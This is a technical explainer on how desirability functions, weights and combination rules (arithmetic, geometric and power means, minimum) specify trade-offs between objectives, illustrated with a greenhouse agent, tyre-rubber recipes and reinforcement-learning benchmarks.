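# Desirability functions, weights and thresholds: how trade-offs between objectives are specified, and how one objective crowds out the others

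## Why several objectives need a rule for trading them off

A desirability function is a curve that converts the level of one desired property into a score, usually from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully satisfactory). Engineers use these curves when a product has to meet several requirements at once. They score each requirement, decide how heavily each score should count, and combine the scores into a single number, the overall desirability, which they then try to maximize. People who train software agents have the same problem whenever they want more than one thing from an agent, and many of them use a similar method. The consequences of combining the scores are hard to foresee, because an agent that pursues the combined number may spend its effort in a way that nobody had in mind when drawing the separate curves.

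### A greenhouse with ten working hours

For example, an agent might run a greenhouse and have 10 working hours a day. An hour of pumping adds 10 units to the day's water level, and an hour of planting adds 6 units to the day's food level. Some versions of the example also allow deliveries, which earn 1 point an hour. Extra work on one day cannot make up for a shortfall on another. If the agent pumps for p hours, plants for q hours and delivers for r hours, then p + q + r can be at most 10, and the day's work adds 10p units of water, 6q units of food and r points.

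The designer of this agent wants enough water and enough food. Each of these is an objective, something a designer wants from an agent. An objective needs an outcome variable, a quantity that someone can measure, and here the variables are the water and food levels. Finding the variable is often harder than in a greenhouse. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) use the example of a car journey. They start from what people first ask for, such as avoiding tolls, and keep asking why it matters until they reach something more basic, in this case low cost. Then they look for a way to measure it. Cost and time are simple to measure, in dollars and seconds per trip. For avoiding collisions, they suggest peak acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. These are rough stand-ins, because a driver who brakes hard to miss a pedestrian does badly on both.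 Shi and Knox recognise that an agent can game such stand-ins, so they suggest using several at once. Gaming all of them would then require behaviour close to what the designer wanted. This is sensible, but it gives the designer more variables to combine.

A learning agent normally receives a reward rather than any of this directly. The reward is a number that arrives as the agent acts, and training pushes the agent to increase it. Training produces a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the greenhouse, the policy determines how many hours go to each job. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual aim as a policy that earns the most total reward over time.

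Designers combine several objectives into that one number largely by trial and error, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021). In its example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, the engineer assigns a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to the power produced in each time step, and a negative reward to each step in which farmers get too little water. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at the resulting policy, and changes the numbers and retrains if the behaviour is unsatisfactory. Hayes and colleagues object that this process tries only a few of the possible trade-offs, so an acceptable result may still be far from the best one. They also object that an engineer who picks the size of the flood penalty is deciding how much flood risk a valley should bear for its electricity, a choice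 they think belongs to a government.

### What the Pareto front leaves open

Some comparisons need no trade-off. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a buyer who wants a low price and a high top speed and has four cars to choose from: a VW Beetle (€3,000, 120 km/h), a BMW (€50,000, 210 km/h), a Lincoln (€60,000, 130 km/h) and a Ferrari (€100,000, 232 km/h). The BMW is both cheaper and faster than the Lincoln, so the buyer can rule out the Lincoln. Of the remaining three, no car is both cheaper and faster than another. These three form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is the set of options where switching from one to another improves one objective only by worsening another. If the buyer also wants a long car, the eight-metre Lincoln joins the front, which then includes all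 four cars.

The greenhouse also has a Pareto front. If we ignore deliveries and assume for now that more water and more food are always better, every way of splitting all ten hours between pumping and planting lies on the front, because moving an hour from pumping to planting always loses 10 units of water and gains 6 units of food.

| Hours pumping | Hours planting | Water level | Food level |
|---|---|---|---|
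| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 80 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 48 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

The Pareto front rules out only idling. A day with 100 units of water and no food is on the front, just as an even split is, so Pareto optimality doesn't show that an agent has balanced its objectives well.

Frommann (2026) concludes in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* that engineers who need a single design, rather than a list of candidates, need a function that yields one number or an equivalent model of preferences. Scalarisation is the general term for any rule that reduces several objectives to one number. Roijers and colleagues write it as f(V, w), where V lists the value a policy achieves on each objective and w lists the weights. Without f, comparing policies by V gives only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of policies but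 not others.

An agent that has to act cannot leave the trade-off between its objectives undecided. Each hour, the greenhouse agent must pump water, plant food, or stand idle, which is worse than either. By evening it has split its ten hours in some way, and that split implies how much water is worth how much food, whether or not anyone wrote this down. Even an agent that chooses between pumping and planting by tossing a coin every hour follows a rule of sorts, which treats 10 units of water and 6 units of food as equally good.

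Roijers and colleagues assume in their survey, without proving it, that someone combines a policy's several values into one before the policy is used, even if this step "may be implicit and hidden" in the user's thinking. It is hard to deny that action requires some rule, but the rule need not reduce the values to a single number. An agent could put water first and use the food level only to break ties. It could treat a minimum water level as a constraint, ranking any policy that meets it above any that doesn't. Or it could choose inconsistently, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no single number would fit its choices.

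Designers can also postpone the trade-off, though someone still has to make it eventually. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that has to weigh travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning the system every day may take too long. The designer can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes the best one for each possible price, then pick from the set once the price is known. In another example, a new train line would spoil a beautiful view, and a committee whose members disagree about what the view is worth chooses among finished plans. People often find that easier than stating the view's worth in the abstract.

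The opposite objection is that all this overcomplicates a simple matter. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time. On that view, the several objectives are real, and the designer only has to combine them into that number. A reader raised a similar point with Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert about their essay for people who work on AI safety, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* ("RL" is reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward). The reader asked whether an agent that computes a list of values and then applies a function to it is doing ordinary single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. In a sense it is, but the same reader said that separate values have two advantages over the final number,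 because a person can inspect them and can change the function while the agent is running.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has smashed a vase and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot keeps only one number for all its objectives, it can answer that swerving would have lowered that number by 3.451. If it keeps its objectives separate, it can answer that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner may then correct the estimate, by replying that the robot has overestimated the risk to the dog, or correct the trade-off, by replying that so small a risk was worth taking.

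### The four decisions

A designer who builds the rule deliberately has four things to decide. One is the scoring curve for each objective. The greenhouse designer has to decide what score to give 60 units of water and whether 80 units should score higher. The score may climb smoothly, or it may jump at a threshold, a level at which the score (or the agent's rule for choosing) changes abruptly. Many curves flatten out on the way to a target, the level that counts as fully satisfactory, so each further unit adds less than the one before. This is called diminishing returns.

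The designer then chooses whether to add the scores, multiply them or look only at the worst. This choice determines how much compensation the rule allows, meaning how far a good score on water can make up for a bad score on food. Choosing the weights is a separate decision, although people easily confuse the two. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one objective's score counts. Many designers guess the weights and adjust them later. Shi and Knox propose to work them out from a person's answers to a series of hypothetical comparisons. Frommann cautions that the effect of a weight in a weighted sum depends heavily on the scale of the quantity it multiplies, so the same weight can mean different things in different problems.

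The fourth decision, and the easiest to miss, is the period over which a score applies. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who cares about speed, cost and comfort. The commuter may want a reasonable balance on every journey, or may accept a mix of fast, expensive trips and slow, cheap ones that balances out over the month. These two preferences call for different methods. In the greenhouse, each day counts separately, so the period is fixed and only the curves, the combination and the weights remain to be decided.

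### From quality control to reinforcement learning

E. C. Harrington proposed desirability functions for manufacturing in 1965, in "The Desirability Function" in the journal *Industrial Quality Control*, and Derringer and Suich gave them a more flexible family of curves in 1980. Emmerich and Deutz trace two ideas to Harrington's approach: improving a quality past a certain level adds little, so attention should move to other qualities, and a product that falls below a certain level on one quality is unacceptable however good it is otherwise. The related field of multi-attribute utility theory studies more generally how to express a person's preferences over several qualities as one function. Emmerich and Deutz illustrate it with a car buyer whose satisfaction hardly grows with top speeds above 180 km/h. Reinforcement learning began with a single reward, which researchers later replaced with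 a list containing one entry for each objective. Even so, Hayes and colleagues complained in 2021 that most of the research still assumed either one objective or a plain weighted sum.

*Multiple responses*, a page in an engineering handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, works through Derringer and Suich's own example. A manufacturer is developing rubber for tyre treads and can vary three ingredients: silica, a silane coupling agent and sulphur. Resistance to abrasion and a measure of stiffness should both be high. Elongation at break should be close to 500 and must be between 400 and 600. Hardness should be close to 67.5 and must be between 60 and 75. The engineers use 20 trial batches to estimate how the ingredients affect each property, then search for the recipe with the highest overall desirability. The best recipe scores 1.0 for stiffness, 0.76 for hardness, 0.49 for elongation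 and only 0.34 for abrasion resistance, which combine to 0.596. NIST calls the statistical fit for stiffness "quite poor", so the perfect score is doubtful.

The method remains popular in industry, partly because engineers set their preferences at the start. *A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) classes it as an "a priori" method because the engineer fixes weights and bounds before the search begins. This is fairly safe for a tyre compound, since the engineers can look at the winning recipe, mix a confirming batch, and change a desirability curve if they dislike the result. It is riskier for an agent that acts every hour, which may carry out many choices before anyone checks them.

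### Two ways the greenhouse can go wrong

The greenhouse can still have two kinds of disappointing day even if the designer has made all four decisions and the agent maximises exactly the number it was given.

On one of them, a single objective takes all ten hours. By evening, the tank holds 100 units of water and nothing has been planted. Where deliveries are allowed, the day instead ends with ten points earned and no water or food. This is crowding out, in which one objective absorbs so much effort that the others are neglected. Smith and colleagues list this danger among their field's unsolved problems and call it objective calibration. Designers have to put quite different values on a common numerical scale, and they have no general way to ensure that one of them does not dominate.

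On the other day, the agent stops pumping exactly when the water level reaches the threshold at which the score jumps, then turns to something else, leaving no margin for a leak. Smith and colleagues describe earlier agents of a related design, which work on a safety objective up to a set level and only then turn to performance. Whether stopping there is a fault depends on where the threshold came from. If the plants need that amount and no more, the agent has done well to stop. But the designer may have chosen a round number and hoped for some reserve without including it in the score.

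On both days, the gauges are accurate and the water is really in the tank. People often associate reward hacking, which means gaining a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, with an agent that tampers with a gauge or exploits a bad measurement, but neither happens here.

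## Turning one objective into a score

Suppose the greenhouse plants wilt if the day's water level is 20 or lower and gain nothing more once it reaches 60. The score should then be 0 at the lower limit of 20 and 1 at the target of 60. The designer still has to choose the shape of the curve between them, which matters because an agent with limited hours compares what one more hour would add to each score. The slope at any level is how much one more unit of water adds to the score, so an hour of pumping adds a lot where the curve is steep, and the agent may as well do something else where it is flat.

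### Limits, a target and an exponent

Derringer and Suich's curves are the easiest to read. When more is better, the score for a level y between the lower limit L and the target T is

d(y) = ((y − L) / (T − L))^s

The score is 0 below the limit L and 1 above the target T. Between them, it is the fraction of the distance from L to T that the level has covered, raised to an exponent s that the designer chooses. A water level of 40 is halfway, so the fraction is 0.5. An exponent of 1 gives a score of 0.5, an exponent of 2 lowers it to 0.25, and an exponent of 0.5 raises it to 0.71. The table gives the score after each hour of pumping, with the gain from the latest hour in brackets.

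| Hours pumping | Water level | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.50 (+0.50) | 0.25 (+0.25) | 0.06 (+0.06) |
| 4 | 40 | 0.71 (+0.21) | 0.50 (+0.25) | 0.25 (+0.19) |
| 5 | 50 | 0.87 (+0.16) | 0.75 (+0.25) | 0.56 (+0.31) |
| 6 | 60 | 1 (+0.13) | 1 (+0.25) | 1 (+0.44) |
| 7 | 70 | 1 (0) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |

The exponent matters only when planting competes with pumping for the same hours. If water were the only objective, six hours of pumping would earn full marks on all three curves. With an exponent of 0.5, the first hour past the limit earns half the available score, so the agent has good reason to pump for that hour and then switch to planting. With an exponent of 2, the last hour before the target is worth seven times as much as the first hour past the limit, so the agent has more reason to continue the longer it pumps.

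The curve with exponent 0.5 is concave and the one with exponent 2 is convex. (The NIST handbook page reverses these labels.) Only exponents below 1 give diminishing returns all the way to the target. Emmerich and Deutz plot a curve with an exponent of 1.5, on which each unit adds more than the one before until the score abruptly stops rising.

In *The desirability Package*, the guide to a software package for these curves, Kuhn (2016) uses the exponent to make a score easier or harder to earn. He plots exponents of 0.2 and 5, which would give our half-filled greenhouse scores of 0.87 and 0.03. He also suggests using the exponent when one property matters more than the others. This works if the designer later multiplies the scores, because the exponent then acts exactly like a weight. If the designer adds them, a high exponent on water means that the first units past the limit add almost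 nothing to the total, and an agent short of hours may give up on water.

When less is better, Derringer and Suich reverse the curve. The score is 1 up to the target T and falls to 0 at an upper limit U. Between T and U, it is ((U − y) / (U − T))^s. When the objective has to hit a target, they join a rising piece to a falling one, and each piece can have its own exponent. Suppose the roots rot at 80 units. With limits of 20 and 80, a target of 60 and both exponents at 1, levels of 40 and 70 both score 0.5, so ten units too many lower the score as much as twenty too few. An objective for which both too little and too much are bad is called homeostatic.

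An extremely large or small exponent makes the curve almost a step. With an exponent of 20, a water level of 50 scores only 0.003, and nearly all of the increase comes in the last few units before the target. With an exponent of 0.05, a level of 30 already scores 0.93. In the limit, the score jumps from 0 to 1 at the target if the exponent grows without bound, and just above the lower limit if it shrinks to zero. The designer can also get a step by raising the lower limit until it meets the target. A step rewards an agent only for crossing the threshold, which gives it peculiar incentives near that point.

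The exponent also affects how the agent treats risk. Suppose an unreliable pump leaves the water level at either 20 or 60, with equal probability. Its average score is 0.5 on all three curves. A reliable pump that always gives 40 scores 0.71, 0.5 or 0.25 for exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2. So an agent that maximises its average score prefers the reliable pump if the exponent is 0.5 and the unreliable one if it is 2. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem (2005) raise the same issue for product design in *Distribution of Desirability Index in Multicriteria Optimization using Desirability Functions*. Engineers usually predict a recipe's average result and score that. They could instead average the scores of all its possible results, and the two methods mostly pick different recipes.

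### Harrington's exponential curves

Harrington's curves are smoother and somewhat harder to read. When more is better, the score is

d(y) = exp(−exp(−(b₀ + b₁y)))

Few people could pick b₀ and b₁ by eye, but software can calculate them. RDocumentation's *harrington1* page describes a function in the statistical language R that takes two levels and a score for each, then works out the constants. If the greenhouse designer gives a level of 20 a score of 0.1 and a level of 60 a score of 0.9, then b₀ is about −2.38 and b₁ about 0.077. A level of 40 then scores 0.61. The curve is S-shaped and steepest at a level of about 31, where ten more units add roughly 0.28 to the score. The score never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a seventh hour of pumping, which adds nothing on Derringer and Suich's curves, still adds 0.05 here. An agent with no better way to raise its score will therefore keep pumping past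 the target.

For hitting a target, Weihs and Trautmann give Harrington's formula as

d = exp(−|y′|^n), where y′ = (2y − (U + L)) / (U − L)

The rescaling puts the target at 0 and the two limits at −1 and 1, so both limits score 1/e, or about 0.37, for any exponent n. Anyone used to Derringer and Suich's curves could easily get this wrong, because a level at the limit scores 0 on those. With limits of 20 and 100 and a target of 60, a water level of 40 scores 0.49 if n is 0.5, 0.61 if n is 1 and 0.78 if n is 2. Trautmann, Steuer and Mersmann (2019), in *harrington2*, note that values of n below 1 penalise even small misses, while values above 1 give a rounder top. They also require the limits to be symmetrical around the target, so a designer who thinks 20 units too many is worse than 20 too few can't express that with this curve.

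### The squared distance from a target

A designer can also skip limits and exponents and penalise the squared distance from the target, −(y − T)². With a target of 60, a water level of 40 scores −400, a level of 50 scores −100, and a level of 60 scores 0. Below the target, the score rises at a rate of 2(T − y) per unit, which shrinks steadily to zero as the level approaches the target. The first hour of pumping into an empty tank, from 0 to 10, gains 1,100 points, and the sixth, from 50 to 60, gains 100. The curve has no corners or flat stretches, and it rises towards the target from both sides.

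A quadratic penalty is awkward to combine with a food score that runs from 0 to 1, because it has no lower bound and depends on the units. If the designer measures water in units half as large, every penalty quadruples. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a collection of simulated control tasks for testing learning algorithms, includes one task with a quadratic reward of this kind. The task has the advantage that its best policy can be calculated exactly, but the paper leaves it out of the benchmark because its reward and controls are both unbounded.

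Unbounded penalties can also disrupt training. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) studies language models that estimate how long events on a transport network will last. The obvious reward is the negative of the absolute error. The researchers argue that, because durations vary widely, this reward makes the training updates erratic and can cause training to collapse. They therefore compare it with two rewards that stay between 0 and 1. The first is a step function that equals 1 if the error e is smaller than a tolerance δ and 0 otherwise. The second equals 1 − (e/δ)^α within the tolerance and 0 outside it, with α at least 1.

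The last formula resembles Derringer and Suich's, but its exponent has the opposite effect because it applies to the remaining error rather than to the progress made. If α is 2, an error of half the tolerance earns 0.75, whereas an exponent of 2 on Derringer and Suich's curve would give 0.25. The reward is therefore steepest at the edge of the tolerance and levels off near the correct answer. An unreadable answer counts as an error of exactly δ, so under the raw-error formula, a model likely to miss by more than δ would score higher by writing nonsense.

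### Flat stretches and corners

Designers often want a curve to be flat at the top because this frees effort for other objectives, as the full score for stiffness did in the tyre example.

A flat stretch at the bottom of a curve is a problem for an agent that learns by trying small changes. Suppose the greenhouse agent currently pumps for one hour a day and experiments with half an hour more or less. Its water level varies between 5 and 15, which always scores 0 on Derringer and Suich's curves, so it has no evidence that more pumping would help. An agent that could calculate the score of every possible day in advance would see that six hours earns a 1, but this one has no direction to follow until it happens to pump for more than two hours.

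The problem gets worse with many objectives. Kuhn's package combines scores by their geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a single 0 makes the overall score 0 and hides any improvement in the others. He notes that with many properties it may be hard to find any option that scores acceptably on all of them. His package therefore lets the user replace zeros with a small positive number. The score for that objective is still flat over the same stretch, but improvements in the others now raise the overall score.

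Corners, where the slope of the curve changes abruptly, cause a different problem. With an exponent of 1, one more unit of water adds 0.025 to the score just below the target and nothing just above it. No exponent removes every corner. An exponent of 2 smooths the curve at the lower limit but sharpens the corner at the target, because it doubles the slope just below it. An exponent of 0.5 halves that slope but makes the curve infinitely steep at the lower limit.

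Many optimisation programs use the slope to set the direction and size of each step. On a smooth hill, the slope shrinks near the peak, so the steps get shorter and the program settles. On a pointed hill, the slope is as steep next to the peak as it is lower down, so the program may overshoot repeatedly. This matters because good solutions are often exactly at the peak. In Kuhn's worked example, a chemical process should convert as much material as possible while keeping an activity measure close to 57.5. The best settings give a predicted conversion of 95.1% and an activity of 57.5, exactly at the peak of the activity curve. When he restricts the settings further, conversion falls to 92.5% but activity stays at 57.5.

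Kuhn handles the corners in the curves with a search method that compares scores and never calculates a slope. It can get stuck on a minor peak, so he starts it from 125 different places and keeps the best result. *Multi-Criteria-Optimisation and Desirability Indices* (1999) concludes that slope-based methods are not generally suitable for optimising combined desirability scores. JMP, a statistics program, uses different curves instead. Its *Construction of Desirability Functions* (2026) explains that Derringer and Suich's forms are not smooth and don't always work well with JMP's optimiser, which follows the slope (gradient descent) for continuous variables.

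Corners are usually less of a problem in reinforcement learning, because most agents don't calculate the slope of the reward curve. They try actions and compare the rewards. A wide flat stretch is still a problem, because all the actions that land on it get the same reward.

### Smooth replacements

In 1996, Del Castillo, Montgomery and McCarville proposed removing the corner at the target in Derringer and Suich's curve by replacing a short section around it with a piece of a fourth-degree polynomial. The new piece matches the old curve's height and slope at both ends, so the optimiser doesn't meet a corner at either join. The polynomial has five coefficients, so it takes five conditions to determine them, and the engineer has to work them out again for every property that has a target. The algebra is laborious, but the method changes the designer's stated preferences very little because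 most of the original curve stays the same.

Other replacements change the whole curve. In 2001, Gibb and colleagues suggested an S-shaped logistic curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−(y − a)/b)), where a is the level that scores 0.5 and b sets how gradual the rise is. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem use the cumulative normal distribution, which has a similar shape. They fit it so that its midpoint falls halfway between the two limits and the limits score about 0.02 and 0.98. If the greenhouse designer uses limits of 20 and 60, a water level of 40 scores 0.5, as it does on the straight line.

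An hour of pumping still adds different amounts to the score on the two curves. On the straight line, each hour adds 0.25 as the level rises from 20 to 60. On the normal curve, the hour that takes the level from 20 to 30 adds 0.14, the next two add 0.34 each, and the one from 50 to 60 adds 0.14. The designer may have chosen the normal curve only to help the optimiser, but it also makes pumping in the middle of the range add more to the score than pumping at either end.

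In JMP, the user can drag three control points, marked low, middle and high, and the program draws a smooth curve through them. For objectives to maximise or minimise, it uses cubic pieces between the points and exponential tails beyond them. For targets, it joins two halves of bell curves, which can have different widths, so the curve doesn't have to be symmetric as it does in Harrington's formula. The low and high points can never reach exactly 0 or 1. This keeps the curve sloped everywhere, but also means no water level is strictly unacceptable. A designer who wants an absolute minimum has to add it as a separate constraint or accept that a very good food score might make up for a terrible water score.

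*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) gives a recent example of such a tail. It describes an agent that learns to control the shape of the plasma in a fusion experiment. The researchers turn the distance between the actual and desired shapes into a score, with a "good" limit of 0 cm and a "bad" limit of 8 cm. By their formula, a perfect match scores 1, an error of 4 cm scores 0.37, 8 cm scores 0.1 and 16 cm scores about 0.006. The score therefore still rises slightly when a badly placed plasma moves closer to the target, though the researchers end the attempt if the error exceeds 16 cm. The curve is steepest at the target, where the first centimetre of error lowers the score by 0.18, so the agent has a strong incentive to be precise.

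### The tolerance function

Tassa and colleagues built the same device into the DeepMind Control Suite in 2018. Their function, tolerance(), takes a lower and an upper bound and gives any value between them a score of 1. Values outside the bounds score 0 unless the designer sets a margin, in which case the score falls gradually outside the bounds. The designer uses the value_at_margin setting to choose how low the score should be at the end of the margin.

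In the greenhouse, the designer could set the lower bound to 60, leave the upper bound infinite, and choose a margin of 40 and a value of 0.1 at the margin. With a bell-shaped fall-off, a water level of 40 then scores 0.56, a level of 20 scores 0.1 and an empty tank scores 0.006. The bell curve is flat where it meets the bound, so the score has no corner there. Designers can choose from several shapes. Some never reach 0, so their value at the margin must be positive, while others reach 0 at the margin and stay there.

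ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, from a set of simulated robot tasks, contains an adapted copy of the function. It defaults to a bell shape with a value of 0.1 at the margin, but the default margin is 0, so a designer who forgets to set one gets a step function instead of a bell.

Some tasks in the Control Suite have a linear reward instead of a curved one. A simulated two-legged runner called the cheetah earns max(0, min(v/10, 1)) for running at v metres per second. This is Derringer and Suich's curve with a lower limit of 0, a target of 10 and an exponent of 1. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 is useful because their averages and products stay in that range. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps, each worth at most 1, so an agent can earn at most 1,000 on these tasks.

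Tassa and colleagues also provide some evidence on how much a flat stretch hinders learning. In one task, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole hinged to it and then balance the pole. In another, the pole starts near upright and the agent only has to balance it. Each task has a version with a smooth reward and a version with a "sparse" reward of either 0 or 1 at each step. The table shows the average scores of three learning algorithms after 100 million training steps.

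| Algorithm | Swing-up, smooth | Swing-up, sparse | Balance, smooth | Balance, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 521.7 | 4.5 | 917.4 | 878.5 |
| A3C | 558.4 | 179.8 | 951.6 | 857.4 |
| D4PG | 845.5 | 808.4 | 966.9 | 1,000.0 |

These scores are not fully comparable, because the smooth reward gives partial credit for a pole that is only partly raised. But a score of 4.5 out of 1,000 means that DDPG's pole was almost never where it should be. D4PG did nearly as well with the sparse reward as with the smooth one, so a better algorithm can sometimes make up for a poor curve. It collected experience with 32 copies of the agent at once, which may have helped it find the reward by chance. When the pole started near upright, all three algorithms did well with the sparse reward, because they began close to the states that earn it and needed a slope much less to guide them there.

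## Combining the scores: sums, products and minima

Every possible greenhouse day gets one score from the water curve and another from the food curve, and the designer has to decide how much a day with a good water score and a poor food score is worth.

To compare the usual rules, we can leave out deliveries and give both objectives the same straight-line curve, with a lower limit of 20, a target of 60 and an exponent of 1. If the agent pumps for p hours and plants for the rest of the ten, the water level is 10p and the food level is 6(10 − p). The scores are

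water score = (10p − 20) / 40 = 0.25p − 0.5, for p between 2 and 6

food score = (60 − 6p − 20) / 40 = 1 − 0.15p, for p between 0 and 6.67

The water score is 0 with less than two hours of pumping and stays at 1 with more than six. Between two and six hours, moving an hour from planting to pumping adds 0.25 to the water score and takes 0.15 off the food score.

### Three rules, three different days

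The weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. If water and food both have a weight of 0.5, the overall score is

0.5(0.25p − 0.5) + 0.5(1 − 0.15p) = 0.25 + 0.05p

The average score rises with every hour of pumping until the water score reaches 1 at p = 6. More pumping after that only lowers the food level. The best day therefore has six hours of pumping, with water at 60 (score 1.0) and food at 24 (score 0.1), for an average of 0.55. The food level is barely above its limit, and the agent stops pumping only because the water score no longer rises.

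A day spent only planting averages 0.5, almost as much. An agent that starts there and tries small changes will stay there, because the water curve is flat at that point. It would have to jump to more than five hours of pumping to improve its score.

The weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With equal weights, this is the square root of the product of the two scores, so the agent may as well maximise the product:

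(0.25p − 0.5)(1 − 0.15p) = −0.0375p² + 0.325p − 0.5

The slope of this curve is 0.325 − 0.075p, which is zero at p = 4.33. The levels are then 43.3 and 34, and the scores are 0.58 and 0.35.

The third rule is to take the minimum of the two scores. The water score rises with p and the food score falls, so the minimum is highest where the two scores are equal. Setting 0.25p − 0.5 equal to 1 − 0.15p gives 0.4p = 1.5, or p = 3.75. Both levels are then 37.5 and both scores are 0.44.

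### How far a good score can make up for a bad one

All three rules belong to one family, the power mean. With weights v and u for water and food, it is

(v × water score^k + u × food score^k)^(1/k)

Setting k to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As k approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as k falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The harmonic mean, at k = −1, lies between the geometric mean and the minimum. When k is above 1, the better score counts for more, and as k rises towards infinity, the formula approaches the best score.

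| Rule | k | Hours pumping | Water and food levels | Water and food scores | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 6 | 60 and 24 | 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4.33 | 43.3 and 34 | 0.58 and 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 4.04 | 40.4 and 35.8 | 0.51 and 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 3.75 | 37.5 and 37.5 | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.44 |

For any fixed pair of unequal scores, a higher k gives a higher overall score, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The last column therefore doesn't show that the arithmetic mean finds a better day. The same tyre compound that scored 0.596 under the geometric mean would score 0.65 under the arithmetic mean and 0.34 under the minimum.

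The rules differ in how far a high score can make up for a low one. With equal weights, a small gain in the food score raises the combined score (water score / food score)^(1 − k) times as much as the same gain in the water score, where k is the exponent of the power mean. Suppose the scores are 0.8 for water and 0.2 for food. A gain in food then counts as much as the same gain in water under the arithmetic mean (k = 1), 4 times as much under the geometric mean (k = 0), and 16 times as much under the harmonic mean (k = −1). Under the minimum, a small gain in water does not change the combined score.

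If the food score then halves to 0.1, raising the water score from 0.8 to 0.9 keeps the arithmetic mean the same. Keeping the geometric mean the same would mean doubling the water score to 1.6, which is impossible because scores can't exceed 1.

Weights have no effect on a plain minimum. As k falls towards minus infinity, they drop out of the power mean, as long as none is zero. A designer who uses the minimum and thinks water matters more than food has to express this another way, such as by changing one of the curves.

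### When the weakest objective takes over

How fair the minimum is depends on how easy the two objectives are to improve, although it looks like the fairest rule so far. Suppose poor soil means that an hour of planting yields only 0.5 units of food, and the designer skips the curves and maximises the lower of the two raw levels. The levels are equal when 10p = 0.5(10 − p), which gives p = 0.48. The agent plants for about 9.5 of its ten hours and ends with fewer than 5 units of each. This is crowding out again, but now the objective that improves least per hour takes most of the time.

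The desirability curves can reduce this problem or make it worse. Suppose an hour of planting yields 3 units, so that a full day of planting would bring the food level to 30. Under the minimum, the agent plants for 7.7 hours to get both scores up to 0.08. The geometric mean does little better, as the agent plants for 7.3 hours and scores 0.17 for water and 0.05 for food. Under the arithmetic mean, it would pump for six hours, score 1 for water, and give up on food. If people starve with less than 20 units of food, using the minimum is justified because it makes the agent reach that level. But if the designer picked 20 because it was a round number, the agent gives up nearly all the water score for very little benefit.

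At 0.5 units an hour, even ten hours of planting produce only 5 units, well short of the lower limit. The overall score under the geometric mean or the minimum is then 0 on every possible day, so the agent has no more reason to pump than to stand idle. Maximizing the arithmetic mean still leads to a full score for water.

*A Practical Guide to Optimizing Industrial Thermal Spraying through Comparative Multi-Objective Optimization* treats this sensitivity to a single bad score as a reason to prefer the geometric mean, since good scores elsewhere can't hide a failure. That makes sense for a coating that has to meet every requirement. But a single score of 0 makes the geometric mean 0, so any objective that can score 0 can rule out a plan by itself, and more plans are ruled out as a designer adds such objectives. If each objective independently rules out 5% of the possible plans, three objectives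 leave 86%, 20 leave 36%, and 50 leave only 8%. Real objectives are rarely independent, so the actual percentages could be higher or lower. Still, an agent with a long list of objectives may spend most of its effort avoiding a terrible score on any one of them, and may find that the only plan left is to do almost nothing.

A sum can produce vetoes too if the curves fall steeply enough. Suppose a designer scores each objective as −exp(−v), where v is 0 for a neutral outcome and negative for a bad one. An outcome of −5 scores about −148, while raising another objective from neutral by any amount adds less than 1 to the total. The sum formally allows compensation, but in practice gains on other objectives can't make up for one very bad outcome.

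Under a geometric mean with equal weights, a single score of 0 makes the overall score 0 however many objectives there are, but each added objective dilutes a poor score above 0. If one of two objectives scores 0.1 and the other scores 1, the overall score is 0.32. If one of ten scores 0.1 and the other nine score 1, the overall score is 0.79, which is high enough to make the poor score easy to overlook.

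### Testing the rules on known Pareto fronts

Frommann compared several of these rules on two Pareto fronts defined by formulas, so that no search algorithm could influence the result. Each option has two objective values between 0 and 1, and lower is better. On the convex front, a compromise sacrifices little, and the option with equal values has about 0.373 on each objective. A compromise sacrifices more on the concave front, where the balanced option has about 0.562 on each. For every rule, he tried 99 preference settings and recorded which of 10,001 options came out best.

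On the concave front, the weighted sum of the costs selected only the two extremes, where one cost is 0 and the other is 1. The balanced option has a weighted sum of 0.562 whatever the weights. The extremes have weighted sums equal to the two weights, one of which is always 0.5 or lower. Changing the weights therefore only moves the choice from one extreme to the other.

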